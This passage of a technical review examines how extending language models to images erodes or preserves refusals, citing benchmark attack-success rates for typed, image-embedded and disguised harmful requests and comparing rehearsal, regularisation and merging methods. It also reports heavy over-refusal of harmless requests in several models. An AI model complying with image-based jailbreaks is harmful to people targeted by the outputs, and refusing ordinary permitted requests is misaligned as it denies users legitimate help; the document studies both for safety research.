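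Current models refuse most harmful typed requests. In Li and colleagues' tests, eight of ten models refused more than 90% of them when there was no image, and Qwen3.5-9B refused 99.6%. The researchers had selected requests that models tend to refuse, which raises these rates. They also didn't test the backbones, so a model that refuses 97% of requests may have lost none of its refusals during the extension, or may have lost most of them and regained them afterward.

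#### Apertus before and after

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team extended two Swiss text models, Apertus with 8 and 70 billion weights, to images and sound. They trained the models on trillions of further tokens of text, images and sound, then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million supervised examples (0.4%) were refusals and similar safety examples. The team relied mainly on the later stages for safety.

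| Test | 8B, version 1.0 → 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 → 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 35.2% → 26.5% | 31.9% → 29.1% |
| Toxic continuations of prompts in many languages | 4.7% → 7.9% | 3.7% → 7.0% |
| BBQ, a test of social bias (higher is better) | 65.2% → 67.6% | 68.6% → 80.5% |

The extended models resisted attacks better than the text-only versions but produced toxic text more often, so a single safety score would have been misleading here too. Resistance also depended on the type of attack. The smaller model answered 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of those with a human-written jailbreak.

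The drawback was a large increase in over-refusal. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 81.5% after the remaining stages, and the larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. The team points out that some of these requests are reasonable to refuse, but that can't account for a rise of this size.

We can't tell from the 1.0 and 1.5 models' scores how much refusal the extension removed, because the two had different safety training. The very low refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning suggests that the models refused few requests of any kind at that stage, and that the released models gained most of their caution later. Xu and colleagues have published the model at each major stage, so anyone can check this by giving the same harmful typed requests to the text-only version and every later checkpoint.

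#### Images remain a weak point

Newer models are safer on images than Lee and colleagues' models were, though how much safer is unclear. On MM-SafetyBench, which attacks models through images, attacks on their extended Llama-2 Chat succeeded 96.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues found rates of 18.0% for Gemma 4 12B, 22.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 38.0% and 28.5% for the two Apertus models. The two studies scored answers differently, but the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

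Even so, some models that respond safely to a typed harmful request comply when the same request is put in an image. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three vision-language models that reason before answering, using about 100 requests and adding safety instructions to the prompt.

| Model | Attack success, harm in text | Attack success, harm in image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
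| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

The safety instructions probably lowered all of these rates, so the rates don't show how the models behave without such instructions. In two of the models, the instructions stopped nearly all harmful answers to typed requests but were much less effective for images.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested vision-language models on combinations of text and images in several languages. The average attack success rate was 47.2% when the harm was mainly in the text, nearly 15 percentage points higher than when it was mainly in the image. The models may have understood the written requests better and so given more usable harmful answers. The high rate for text also suggests that a model can reliably refuse common typed requests but refuse less reliably in some other languages and settings.

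Later safety training can also miss an entire type of answer. On one set of harmful requests, Gatys and Palaskar found that Qwen3-VL refused 78.0% when the user wanted an answer in words but only 9.7% when the user wanted something located in the image. After safety training that included both types of request, it refused 92.9% of the first type and 96.5% of the second. The original model could evidently learn these refusals but had not learned them from its earlier training.

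## Early fusion and unified models

The fine-tuned models described so far receive images from a separate encoder and answer in text. An early-fusion model processes pieces of an image the same way it processes words, and it can usually generate images too.

### One sequence and one loss

*Emu3* (2024) describes a model with 8 billion weights that uses the method in its simplest form. A separate network, the image tokenizer, compresses a 512 by 512 pixel picture into a 64 by 64 grid, then replaces each cell with the closest entry in a fixed list of 32,768, called a codebook. This turns the picture into a string of 4,096 tokens. The model's vocabulary contains these image tokens as well as text tokens.

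Next, the software combines a caption and its picture into one sequence: the caption, a marker that opens the image, the image's resolution in plain text, the 4,096 image tokens and a closing marker. Predicting this sequence teaches the model to draw what a caption describes. In part of the data, the caption comes after the picture, which teaches the model to describe pictures.

A single loss trains all the layers on every token uᵢ:

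L = −Σ wᵢ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁).

The weight wᵢ is 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for image tokens, to keep images from dominating the loss. Images still dominate within a captioned picture. With a 50-token caption, the image tokens account for 2,048 of the 2,098 units of weight, or nearly 98%. Emu3 was also trained on ordinary text, so text had a larger share overall. But no part of this loss rewards refusal, which has to come from later training.

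Some unified models share the sequence but produce images by removing noise instead of choosing tokens. During training, the software mixes a clean image x₁ with random noise x₀,

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀,

and the model learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from noise to image. Xie, Yang and Shou (2025), in *Show-o2*, add this image loss to α times the usual text loss, with α = 0.2 in the first stage of training and 1 in the second. When the whole model is training, both losses can change the weights that refusal depends on.

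### Trained from scratch or converted

Emu3 and Meta's Chameleon started from random weights and learned from text and images together. Neither has an earlier text-only version whose safety behavior it could have preserved.

Tar, Show-o2 and Bagel also use a shared sequence, but they are built on Qwen2.5, a finished language model, so it makes sense to compare safety behavior before and after the extension.

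Models built on a pretrained language model are easy to confuse with models trained without one. According to *Emu3*, the developers used no pretrained language model and took only the design of the layers from Llama 2, but Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, list "Llama-8B" as Emu3's backbone. In their tests, Emu3 responded safely to 17.3% of harmful text requests. It had probably never learned to refuse them, so this figure doesn't measure a loss of safety behavior.

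### Three conversions of one language model

Peng and colleagues built Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark of 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. One task involves only text, four involve questions about images, and two involve creating or editing an image. A judge model assesses each response twice, once with a summary of what the user wanted and once without. A response counts as safe only if it passes both times.

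The judge agreed with human labels about 94% of the time in each assessment. With a much larger judge, the share of responses found unsafe in context rose from 23.3% to 31.2% overall, but only from 21.7% to 22.2% on the text task, so the text results, which cover 630 requests, are the most dependable. The benchmark lists three of the unified models as starting from the same chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

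| Model | Training of the backbone's weights | Safe responses to harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None since its release | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | Frozen at first, then all trained | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | All trained in both stages | 66.0% |
| Bagel | Frozen briefly, then all trained | 51.4% |

All three developers eventually trained every weight of the backbone, so which weights they trained can't explain the 38-point spread. The amount of training is a better candidate explanation. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, trained Bagel's backbone on about 5.2 trillion tokens, sampling text-only data 5% of the time. Show-o2's whole-model stage used 9 million image-understanding examples and 16 million image-generation examples. For a smaller version of the model, this stage took 15 hours.

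Xie and colleagues chose the initial freeze to retain language knowledge without a huge text corpus, but it seems to have preserved refusal better than knowledge. On the MMLU exam, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.1%, Bagel 66.7% and Show-o2 49.9%. Show-o2, the conversion that kept the most safety, thus lost far more knowledge than Bagel did. Its answers may be harmless partly because they are worse, but the judge labeled 51.9% of them as refusals, so poor answers can't explain the whole result.

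Three models are too few to show that the amount of training caused the losses. In a smaller version of Tar, built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share of safe responses fell by only 9 points, from 96.5% to 87.6%, compared with 32 points for Tar-7B. It is also unclear which model Bagel started from. Deng and colleagues call it "Qwen2.5," which could mean a chat model or a base model without assistant training. If they used a base model, comparing Bagel with the chat model overstates how much safety the conversion removed.

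#### Attaching a harmless picture

The ranking changes when a harmful typed request comes with a harmless picture. Tar-7B responded safely to 75.6% of these requests, Show-o2 to 56.8% and Bagel to 38.5%. The requests differ from those in the text task, but they aren't much harder for a model with good safety training. Qwen2.5-VL, which answers only in text, responded safely to 98.7% of the text-only requests and 95.8% of those with a picture. Much of the safety that Show-o2 retained on text therefore seems to disappear when an image is present.

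Tar's image tokens may help explain why it did better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision as a Dialect*, built its codebook from the language model's own word embeddings. They selected 65,536 of these embeddings, E, and trained a matrix W to convert them into image tokens:

C = EW.

Each image token thus starts as a transformed word, which could keep the model's activations closer to those it has with text. This idea is untested, and Tar also differs from the other two models in its training data.

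### The first token of the answer

Refusal depends heavily on how an answer begins, so Peng and colleagues measured the probabilities for the first token after each of the 630 text requests.

| Model | Probability on refusal words | Probability of the likeliest token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.942 | 0.971 | 0.097 |
| Tar-7B | 0.173 | 0.857 | 0.537 |
| Bagel | 0.00002 | 0.287 | 2.880 |

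Entropy is higher when probability is spread over more tokens. The researchers suggest that learning to generate images favors variety, which flattens the token probabilities and leaves less for refusal words. This fits Bagel but not Tar-7B, which still gave its most likely token a probability of 0.857. Tar-7B usually gave one token most of the probability, but that token wasn't a refusal word. A simpler explanation is that training on helpful answers taught Tar-7B to begin answering at once.

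The requests contained no images, so poor vision can't be the cause. A shared vocabulary may cause some interference, since the model chooses between words and image tokens at every step. Tar occasionally produced image tokens in tasks that called only for text.

First-token probabilities do not reliably predict how safe the full answer will be. Bagel put almost no probability on refusal words, yet its responses were safe about half the time. Some may have been refusals in other words, and others may have been harmless because they were vague or off topic.

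The judge evidently undercounted refusals by labeling many of them simply as safe answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put 94.2% of its probability on refusal words, but the judge labeled only 27.3% of its answers as refusals. The undercount doesn't affect the safety scores, because both labels count as safe, but it makes refusal rates hard to compare between models.

### Safety training after the modalities are combined

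Several models in Peng and colleagues' tests help separate the effect of a model's design from that of later safety training.

| Model | Starting point | Designed to generate images? | Marked as safety-trained? | Safe responses to harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | Random weights | Yes | No | 17.3% |
| Chameleon | Random weights | Yes | Yes | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | No | No | 64.8% |
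| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | Yes | No | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | No | Yes | 97.8% |

Emu3 and Chameleon are both early-fusion models trained from scratch, and their scores are 82 points apart. The last three models started from the same language model, which had no assistant training. Of these, the model that generates images scored about a point below the untuned model that doesn't, while the safety-trained model scored 33 points higher.

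Janus-Pro is almost as safe as DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base, which also lacks safety training. Peng and colleagues compare Janus-Pro with DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat and treat the larger safety gap as a sign that unification reduces safety, but the base model is the fairer comparison. The models differ in other ways, including their data, but later safety training appears to matter much more than how a model combines its modalities.

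Chameleon also shows that a high safety score can be misleading. It had the highest overall score in the study, 99.3%, but it refused at least 93% of the requests in each of the four image-question tasks. In one of these tasks, the picture and the question are harmful only in combination. Chameleon refused 93.0% of those requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 13.1% and was still safe 90.8% of the time.

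Chameleon scored only 24.5% on MMBench, which asks ordinary questions about images. The score alone doesn't show whether Chameleon refused these questions or answered them badly, and Uni-SafeBench does not test for over-refusal. On MMLU, which is text-only, Chameleon scored 50.8%, close to Qwen2.5-VL's 53.3%, so its low usefulness is specific to images.

Closed models balanced safety and usefulness better. GPT-4o was safe in 94.6% of cases and scored 87.8% on MMBench, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was safe in 87.2% and scored 86.5%. Both models are now old, but they show that a product can be fairly safe and useful across text and images. They are weaker evidence about architecture, because their developers haven't disclosed the designs and filters outside the model may have blocked some requests. GPT-4o's safety average also excludes image generation and editing, where models tend to do worse.

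### Harmful images as output

None of the open models tested in Uni-SafeBench refused any request to create an image. The way they generate images makes refusal difficult. Janus-Pro, for instance, produces exactly 576 image tokens for every picture. Once the software has put it into image-generation mode, the model can't write "I can't help with that" and can only avoid harm by drawing something harmless.

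Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, tested image output in more detail. Their benchmark has 6,802 harmful requests, covering four tasks with image output and three with text output. Most of the requests are disguised, so that each part looks innocent. Three judge models scored the responses, and their average scores correlated closely with human ratings (0.96). These are some of the attack success rates:

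| Model | Typed request, text answer | Same request written in an image, text answer | Typed request for an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.4% | 26.5% | 44.0% |
| Bagel | 54.5% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Show-o2 | 54.1% | 13.2% | 65.8% |
| Janus-Pro | 50.3% | 22.6% | 64.1% |

The researchers conclude that models are less safe when they produce images. The pattern is consistent, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The text and image tasks come from separate lists of harmful goals, so the image requests may be harder to refuse. For Gemini, the researchers also used different models for text and images. Whenever GPT-5 and Gemini refused to create an image, the surrounding system had blocked the request, so these refusals reveal little about what the models themselves had learned.

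The first two columns are easier to compare because they contain the same instructions, first as typed text and then as writing on a white background. None of the five models was more harmful when the request was in the image, whereas in earlier studies this often reduced refusal. The open models rarely refused the disguised requests even in text, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. Some may also have misread the writing, which would explain Show-o2's fall from 54.1% to 13.2%.

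UniSAFE also doesn't reproduce Uni-SafeBench's finding that Show-o2 is much safer than Bagel on harmful text. In UniSAFE, their attack success rates differ by less than half a point. Uni-SafeBench's text requests extend AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful instructions. Show-o2 may have kept its response to those without being any better than Bagel at recognizing disguised ones.

#### When a weaker model looks safer

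The original Show-o had an attack success rate of 15.5% on typed requests, compared with 54.1% for Show-o2. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to Show-o2's riskier Qwen backbone, since Show-o started from the small language model Phi-1.5. *Show-o* (2024) describes training on ordinary web text to maintain the model's language ability.

Show-o's low attack success rate probably reflects limited ability rather than caution. UniSAFE's severity scale gives a refusal 0 points and a harmless answer 1. On requests written in images, Show-o had an attack success rate of 0.0% and an average severity of 1.00, so it must have given harmless answers instead of refusing. It also scored only 27.4% on MMMU's college-level problems.

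The researchers report a correlation of 0.96 between MMMU scores and harmful text output, and take it as evidence that developers neglect safety as they improve their models. The correlation is based on only four models, including Show-o. In some image tasks, a lack of ability limits harm. When a request required combining several pictures, attack success averaged 27.6% for the open models and 39.2% for GPT-5 and Gemini. The researchers suspect that the open models often failed to understand the instructions.

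### Giving each modality its own weights

A unified model can generate images without any change to the weights that produce its text. BLIP3-o keeps Qwen2.5-VL-7B frozen and trains a separate image generator that works from its output. In UniSAFE, its text answers were almost exactly as harmful as those of the frozen model:

| Model | Typed request | Request written in an image | Question about an image |
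|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.7% | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| BLIP3-o | 47.7% | 47.5% | 44.7% |

Both models generated text with some randomness, so differences of about one point are expected. Freezing the backbone preserved its behavior, including its weak resistance to disguised requests, but did not make the new image output safe. BLIP3-o produced harmful images for 61.6% of the harmful image requests.

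BLIP3-o's generator sits outside the language model. A *mixture-of-transformers* brings the modalities closer together by giving each one its own weights inside every layer, while all positions still attend to one another. If position i belongs to modality m, the layer computes its query, key and value as

qᵢ = Q_m hᵢ,  kᵢ = K_m hᵢ,  vᵢ = V_m hᵢ.

After the shared attention step, each position passes through its own modality's feed-forward network. A text-only request uses only the text weights. If those weights come from a safety-trained model and stay frozen, the extended model processes the request exactly as the original model would. LMFusion (2024) uses this design, keeping Llama 3's text weights frozen and training a parallel set for images.

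As with the other frozen designs, the guarantee no longer holds once the conversation includes an image. No one has published a measurement of how often LMFusion refuses in that case.

Bagel shows that adding separate weights does not keep the original model unchanged unless its weights are frozen. Deng and colleagues copied all of Qwen2.5's trainable weights to create a second set, which processes only the tokens used to draw images. The original set handles text and the tokens used to understand images, but the team trained both sets. The image loss can also change the original weights, because the drawing tokens attend to keys and values that those weights produce.

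In a test with a model of 1.5 billion weights, Bagel's design of fully separate sets of weights gave a lower loss for generating images than one shared set or a design that separated only the feed-forward networks. It also generally gave the lowest loss for understanding images. Deng and colleagues infer that the two tasks may pull a model's weights in different directions. If so, separating the weights could also reduce the damage to refusal, though Bagel's Uni-SafeBench result doesn't show such a reduction.

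Other unified models separate the tasks less completely. *G²TR* (2026) describes InternVL-U, which adds a specialized part for generating images to an existing vision-language model. Such a model is certain to keep its refusals on text only if the existing model stays frozen.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers of open unified models have disclosed little about safety training. Deng and colleagues describe four training stages for Bagel, none of which is for safety. Neither of Show-o2's two stages is for safety, although Xie and colleagues warn that people could misuse the model to create false information or fake profiles. Tar's final stage used public collections of conversations about images and a selection of high-quality pictures. Peng and colleagues state that unified models generally receive no further safety training after the conversion.

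More recent documents follow the same pattern. The post-training chapter of *Emu3.5* (2025) has sections on supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a change in how the model generates images, but none on safety. The 2026 roadmap by An and colleagues covers the data, training, deployment and evaluation of natively multimodal models, and it has no safety section either. Developers may have done safety training that the section titles don't show. Apertus 1.5 appears to be an exception, since its developers published both their safety stages and the resulting over-refusal.

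The safety training is missing even though suitable methods were available. The original Emu3 was trained with direct preference optimization, which can also teach refusal. Three people rated several pictures for each prompt on visual appeal and on how well each matched the prompt, and the model learned to prefer the highest-rated picture over the lowest. For a harmful prompt, the second criterion would reward the model for complying.

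## Rehearsing safety data during the extension

Rehearsal counters forgetting by mixing safety examples into the new training data. Let D be the new data and B a small stored set of harmful requests s paired with refusals r. Plain rehearsal minimizes

average over D of −log p(a | x; θ) + β × average over B of −log p(r | s; θ),

where x is a new input, a its sample answer, θ the weights, and β the importance of the safety examples. A developer who simply shuffles 250 safety examples into 5,000 new ones is in effect setting β to 250/5,000, or 0.05.

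A small share of safety data can be enough because its training signal gets stronger as the model forgets. If we treat a refusal as a single choice with probability p, the gradient of the loss −log p with respect to the refusal's score has size 1 − p. The gradient is only 0.01 when p is 0.99, but it grows to 0.9 if p falls to 0.1.

Developers who extend someone else's model rarely have its original safety data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had language models generate substitute examples. They report that rehearsing these examples greatly reduced the loss of safety on several text tasks, with little effect on the new skill.

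### Variants and alternatives

*Dark experience replay* (DER) stores the safety-trained model's outputs as well as the examples. For each stored request it keeps the logits z, the raw scores for every possible token before the model converts them to probabilities. Training then adds

λ × average over B of ‖f(s; θ) − z‖²,

where f gives the current model's logits and λ sets the strength of the term. Logits contain more information than a sample refusal, such as whether the old model was 97% or 60% likely to start with "I". But DER also preserves the old model's faults.

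*Average gradient episodic memory* (A-GEM) uses the stored examples to correct each training step instead of adding them to the loss. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss and gₛ the gradient of the loss on the safety examples. If g·gₛ is negative, a step that helps the new task would raise the safety loss, so the method replaces g with

g − (g·gₛ / ‖gₛ‖²) gₛ.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are g = (3, −1) for the new task's loss and gₛ = (−1, 1) for the safety loss. Training moves against the gradient, so with a step size of 0.1 the weights change by (−0.3, 0.1). To first order, the new task's loss falls by 1.0 and the safety loss rises by 0.4. Since g·gₛ = −4 and ‖gₛ‖² = 2, the corrected gradient is (3, −1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (1, 1). The weights now change by (−0.1, −0.1), which, to first order, leaves the safety loss unchanged but lowers the new task's loss by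 only 0.2.

Alssum and colleagues write that this correction formally ensures the safety loss does not rise. Strictly, the guarantee holds only for very small steps, because curvature can raise the loss even when the first-order term is zero.

*Learning without forgetting* (LwF) needs no safety data. It runs each new training example through both the original model and the current one and penalizes differences between them. The version in *Unforgotten Safety* compares the last layer's activations h, with θ₀ for the safety-trained weights:

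β × average over D of ‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ₀)‖².

The hope is that a model that stays close to the original on the new data will also stay close to it on harmful requests. An extension to images would again have to use the model from the end of the projector stage in place of the original.

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) also works without safety examples during the new training, although it needs some beforehand to estimate the Fisher information Fᵢ of each weight. It adds

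(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)².

The EWC penalty treats each weight separately, but refusal may depend on combinations of weights. Suppose the safety loss depends only on the sum of two weights and rises by 25 times the square of any change in that sum. Raising both weights by 0.1 then increases the loss by 1.0, while raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. Each weight has a Fisher information of 50, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 0.5 in both cases, which is too low for the first change and too high for the second.

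### Results on text tasks

Alssum and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-2-7B. They started from the version without assistant training and used 10,000 supervised examples to teach it to refuse. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained rank-8 adapters on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences or 10,000 programming tasks. For the methods that use stored examples, they supplied safety data equal to 5% of the task data.

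| Method | Attack success after mathematics | Mathematics score | Attack success after film reviews | Attack success after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
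| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Refresh learning is rehearsal with a brief unlearning step before each update. MagMax trains normally, then merges the models from before and after the new task, keeping the larger change for each weight. The three methods that rehearsed or consulted safety examples during training kept attack success below 2% on every task. They reduced task performance by at most about three points, except that refresh learning lowered accuracy on film reviews from 95.4% to 87.3%. EWC protected refusal poorly during the mathematics training and badly hindered learning in programming.

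#### Harmful examples in the new data

In a harder test, 10% of the new data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. After mathematics training, attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time with no protection, 2.3% with DER, 5.8% with SafeInstr (plain rehearsal) and 16.6% with A-GEM. A-GEM uses gradient projection, which is known to struggle when new data directly contradicts the safety examples, as it did here.

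LwF's attack success rate rose from 2.7% with 10% harmful data to 55.6% with 20% and 59.9% with 30%, while DER's never exceeded 4.8%. LwF compares the two models only on the new data and has no separate examples of refusal to counteract the harmful answers. Its result at 10% is doubtful, because the paper reports exactly the same attack success rates for LwF with and without the harmful data on all three tasks. Two of the three task scores also match, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

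DER needed few safety examples. With 50, equal to 1% of the task data, attack success after poisoned mathematics training was 3.5%, and with 250 it was 2.3%. DER also reduced attack success in two other models trained on the mathematics task, from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B.

The drawback of DER was over-refusal. After training on the poisoned data, models protected with DER refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests that look harmful, depending on the task, compared with 1.4% to 3.0% with LwF and about 1% without protection. The paper gives no rate for the model before the new training, so DER may have preserved an existing tendency to refuse such requests or increased it. The stored examples were all harmful requests, so they did not train the model to answer harmless ones.

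These conditions favor rehearsal. The stored examples came from the same collection that had taught the model to refuse, and the researchers had done that safety training themselves with a simple method. The resulting refusals were unusually fragile. After adapter training on school mathematics, attack success was 66.0% here, while Cao and colleagues found it was around 1% in Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained for safety. All three tasks also involve only text.

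### Rehearsing refusals or copying the old model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the two parts of rehearsal separately: training on written refusals and matching the old model's logits. They trained adapters for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summarization and science questions, one task at a time. Each stage used 5,000 task examples plus the same 500 stored examples, of which 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless ones with helpful answers. The table gives averages over three task orders, and its harmless prompts are from XSTest.

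| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, harmless prompts refused | Llama, attack success | Llama, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| With plain rehearsal | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| With DER | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| With both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

DER kept each model's behavior close to the original. This was good for Llama but poor for Mistral, which had answered half of the harmful requests at the start. Plain rehearsal made both models refuse far more requests, including harmless ones. On OR-Bench-Hard, a tougher set of harmless requests, it raised Mistral's refusal rate from 13.0% to 66.4%.

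DER is therefore the better choice when the developer is satisfied with the backbone's behavior and wants to preserve it. Plain rehearsal can improve on a weak backbone, but the developer has to watch for over-refusal, which doesn't show up in the task scores. Mistral's programming score, for instance, stayed between 53 and 54 with every method.

Including more harmless examples in the buffer reduces over-refusal somewhat. With both ingredients and an even split between harmful and harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 points in one task order and 15 in another, but attack success rose by 5.4 and 1.2 points, respectively.

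The order of the tasks also mattered. Without rehearsal, Llama's attack success rate rose to only 10.4% after training on science questions as the first task, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of the orders that put those questions last. A dataset that seems safe when a developer tests it on the original backbone may do much more damage after an extension. With both ingredients of rehearsal, Llama's final rate was between 0.8% and 2.1% in all six possible orders.

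The experiment also casts doubt on the refusal direction as a measure of safety. In Mistral, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.976 after DER and 0.718 after plain rehearsal, yet plain rehearsal produced a far safer model. Removing the current direction from Llama's activations eliminated 71% of its refusals after DER but only 6% after plain rehearsal. After plain rehearsal, Llama's refusals evidently no longer depended on that single direction at the layer the researchers examined.

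A further limitation of DER is that a text-only backbone has no outputs to store for harmful pictures or recordings, so the developer has to supply the refusals.

### Safety examples with images

Such refusals usually come from VLGuard, which Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* as the first public safety dataset for vision-language models. They first tested whether harmful training data explained why extended models become less safe. An automatic classifier flagged 247 unsafe examples in the training data for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA answered 6.5% of a set of harmful typed requests, compared with 3.3% for its backbone, Vicuna 7B. Retraining LLaVA without the flagged examples lowered its rate only to 5.8%.

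The same experiment also compared adapters with full fine-tuning in a real extension to images, which is rare. With the original data, the adapter version did worse than the fully fine-tuned one, answering 10.6% of the harmful requests. With the cleaned data, the two were almost equal, at 6.0% and 5.8%. The researchers suggest that adapters learn more readily from a few harmful examples. The differences are about 20 requests at most, but they don't support the expectation that adapters preserve more refusal.

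VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images, 977 of them harmful. GPT-4 with vision wrote about 3,000 instructions and answers for them. Each harmful image comes with an answer that explains the harm. Each harmless image appears twice, once with a harmless instruction and once with a harmful one, so a model can't learn to decide from the picture alone.

The researchers added this data to LLaVA's training in two ways. In mixed training, they shuffled it into the second stage of the extension, where it made up 0.3% of the data. In training afterwards, they fine-tuned the finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 examples from LLaVA's own training data. The first four rows show how often the 7B model answered harmful requests.

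| Test | Original LLaVA | Mixed training | Training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests | 6.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Typed requests, with an instruction to begin by agreeing | 78.3% | 10.6% | 13.1% |
| Requests written inside an image (FigStep) | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VLGuard's harmful images | 72.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 8.8% | 17.6% | 19.2% |

The 5,000 ordinary examples were needed to keep the model from refusing harmless prompts. After training on VLGuard alone, it refused 58.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, although its average score on image tests hardly changed. Ordinary text from Alpaca prevented these refusals about as well as LLaVA's data.

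The refusals also extended to kinds of harm missing from the training data. A model trained without examples about privacy refused every privacy-related request in VLGuard's set of harmful images. But those test images came from the same sources as the training images, and the same automated process wrote the requests for both. The scoring also counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful.

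#### Mixed and sequential training on Llama-2 Chat

Lee and colleagues tested VLGuard in their extension of Llama-2 Chat 7B and got a less favorable result.

| Training | Attack success on text | Attack success on images | Harmless prompts refused | Average accuracy on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension only | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| VLGuard mixed into the extension | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
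| VLGuard after the extension | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |

Mixing in VLGuard nearly solved the problem for images but not for text. The text average consists mostly of jailbreaks, whose success rate fell only from 58.1% to 48.6%. For plain harmful requests, the rate fell from 26.2% to 15.8%, still more than twice the backbone's. Every VLGuard example contains an image, so the model may have learned to respond safely mainly when the prompt includes one.

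The 3.1% for images is an average over tests of very different sizes. On SIUO, a small test in which a picture and a question are harmless separately but harmful together, attacks still succeeded 39.5% of the time. The model had learned to refuse obviously harmful images much more reliably than harmful combinations.

Safety training after the extension worked for both text and images, but accuracy fell on three benchmarks. The loss is less serious than it looks, because 88% of it came from MME, a test with two possible answers per question, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have stopped answering in the form the scoring software expected, perhaps because it refused or explained itself instead. Accuracy on the other two benchmarks fell by 5.2 and 2.8 points.

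One explanation for the over-refusal is that Lee and colleagues trained on VLGuard alone in this stage, without the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues had found necessary. Llama-2 Chat was also over-cautious before the extension, refusing 68.0% of the same harmless prompts, compared with 73.2% afterward. Vicuna's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose much more, from 27.3% before the extension to 92.8% after the same treatment.

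### Merging a safe model with a helpful one

As an alternative, Lee and colleagues averaged the weights of two models. Both started from the extended Llama-2 Chat. One then received the VLGuard training, with weights θ_safe as the result, and the other received more conversations about images, with weights θ_chat. The merged model has weights

0.4 × θ_safe + 0.6 × θ_chat.

Attack success was 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, and average accuracy on the image tests was 61.6%. Merging restored most of the accuracy lost in safety training, without further training.

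Suppose a model refuses any request that scores 3 or more, and safety training raises the scores of harmful requests from 1 to 9 and those of harmless ones from 1 to 5. The model would then refuse both. If scores change in proportion to the weights, applying 40% of the weight change gives 4.2 for harmful requests and 2.6 for harmless ones, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. Real scores may not change in proportion, and the right percentage depends on the models.

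With Vicuna, merging reduced over-refusal from 92.8% to 31.1% and kept attack success near 1%. Accuracy recovered only partly, to 49.4%, compared with 61.9% for the model trained on conversations. The researchers chose the merging proportion of 0.4 using the same kinds of scores they report as results, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Above all, they didn't compare merging with safety training that includes ordinary examples, which requires only slightly more resources. MagMax's weak results on text tasks show that merging doesn't always preserve refusal.

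### Whether text-only safety data protects images

Safety data with images is harder to collect than text, and each new modality needs its own. Using text alone would therefore be convenient, but published results conflict sharply on whether it is enough.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, conclude that text is enough if the training method is *unlearning*. They trained adapters in two LLaVA models to minimize

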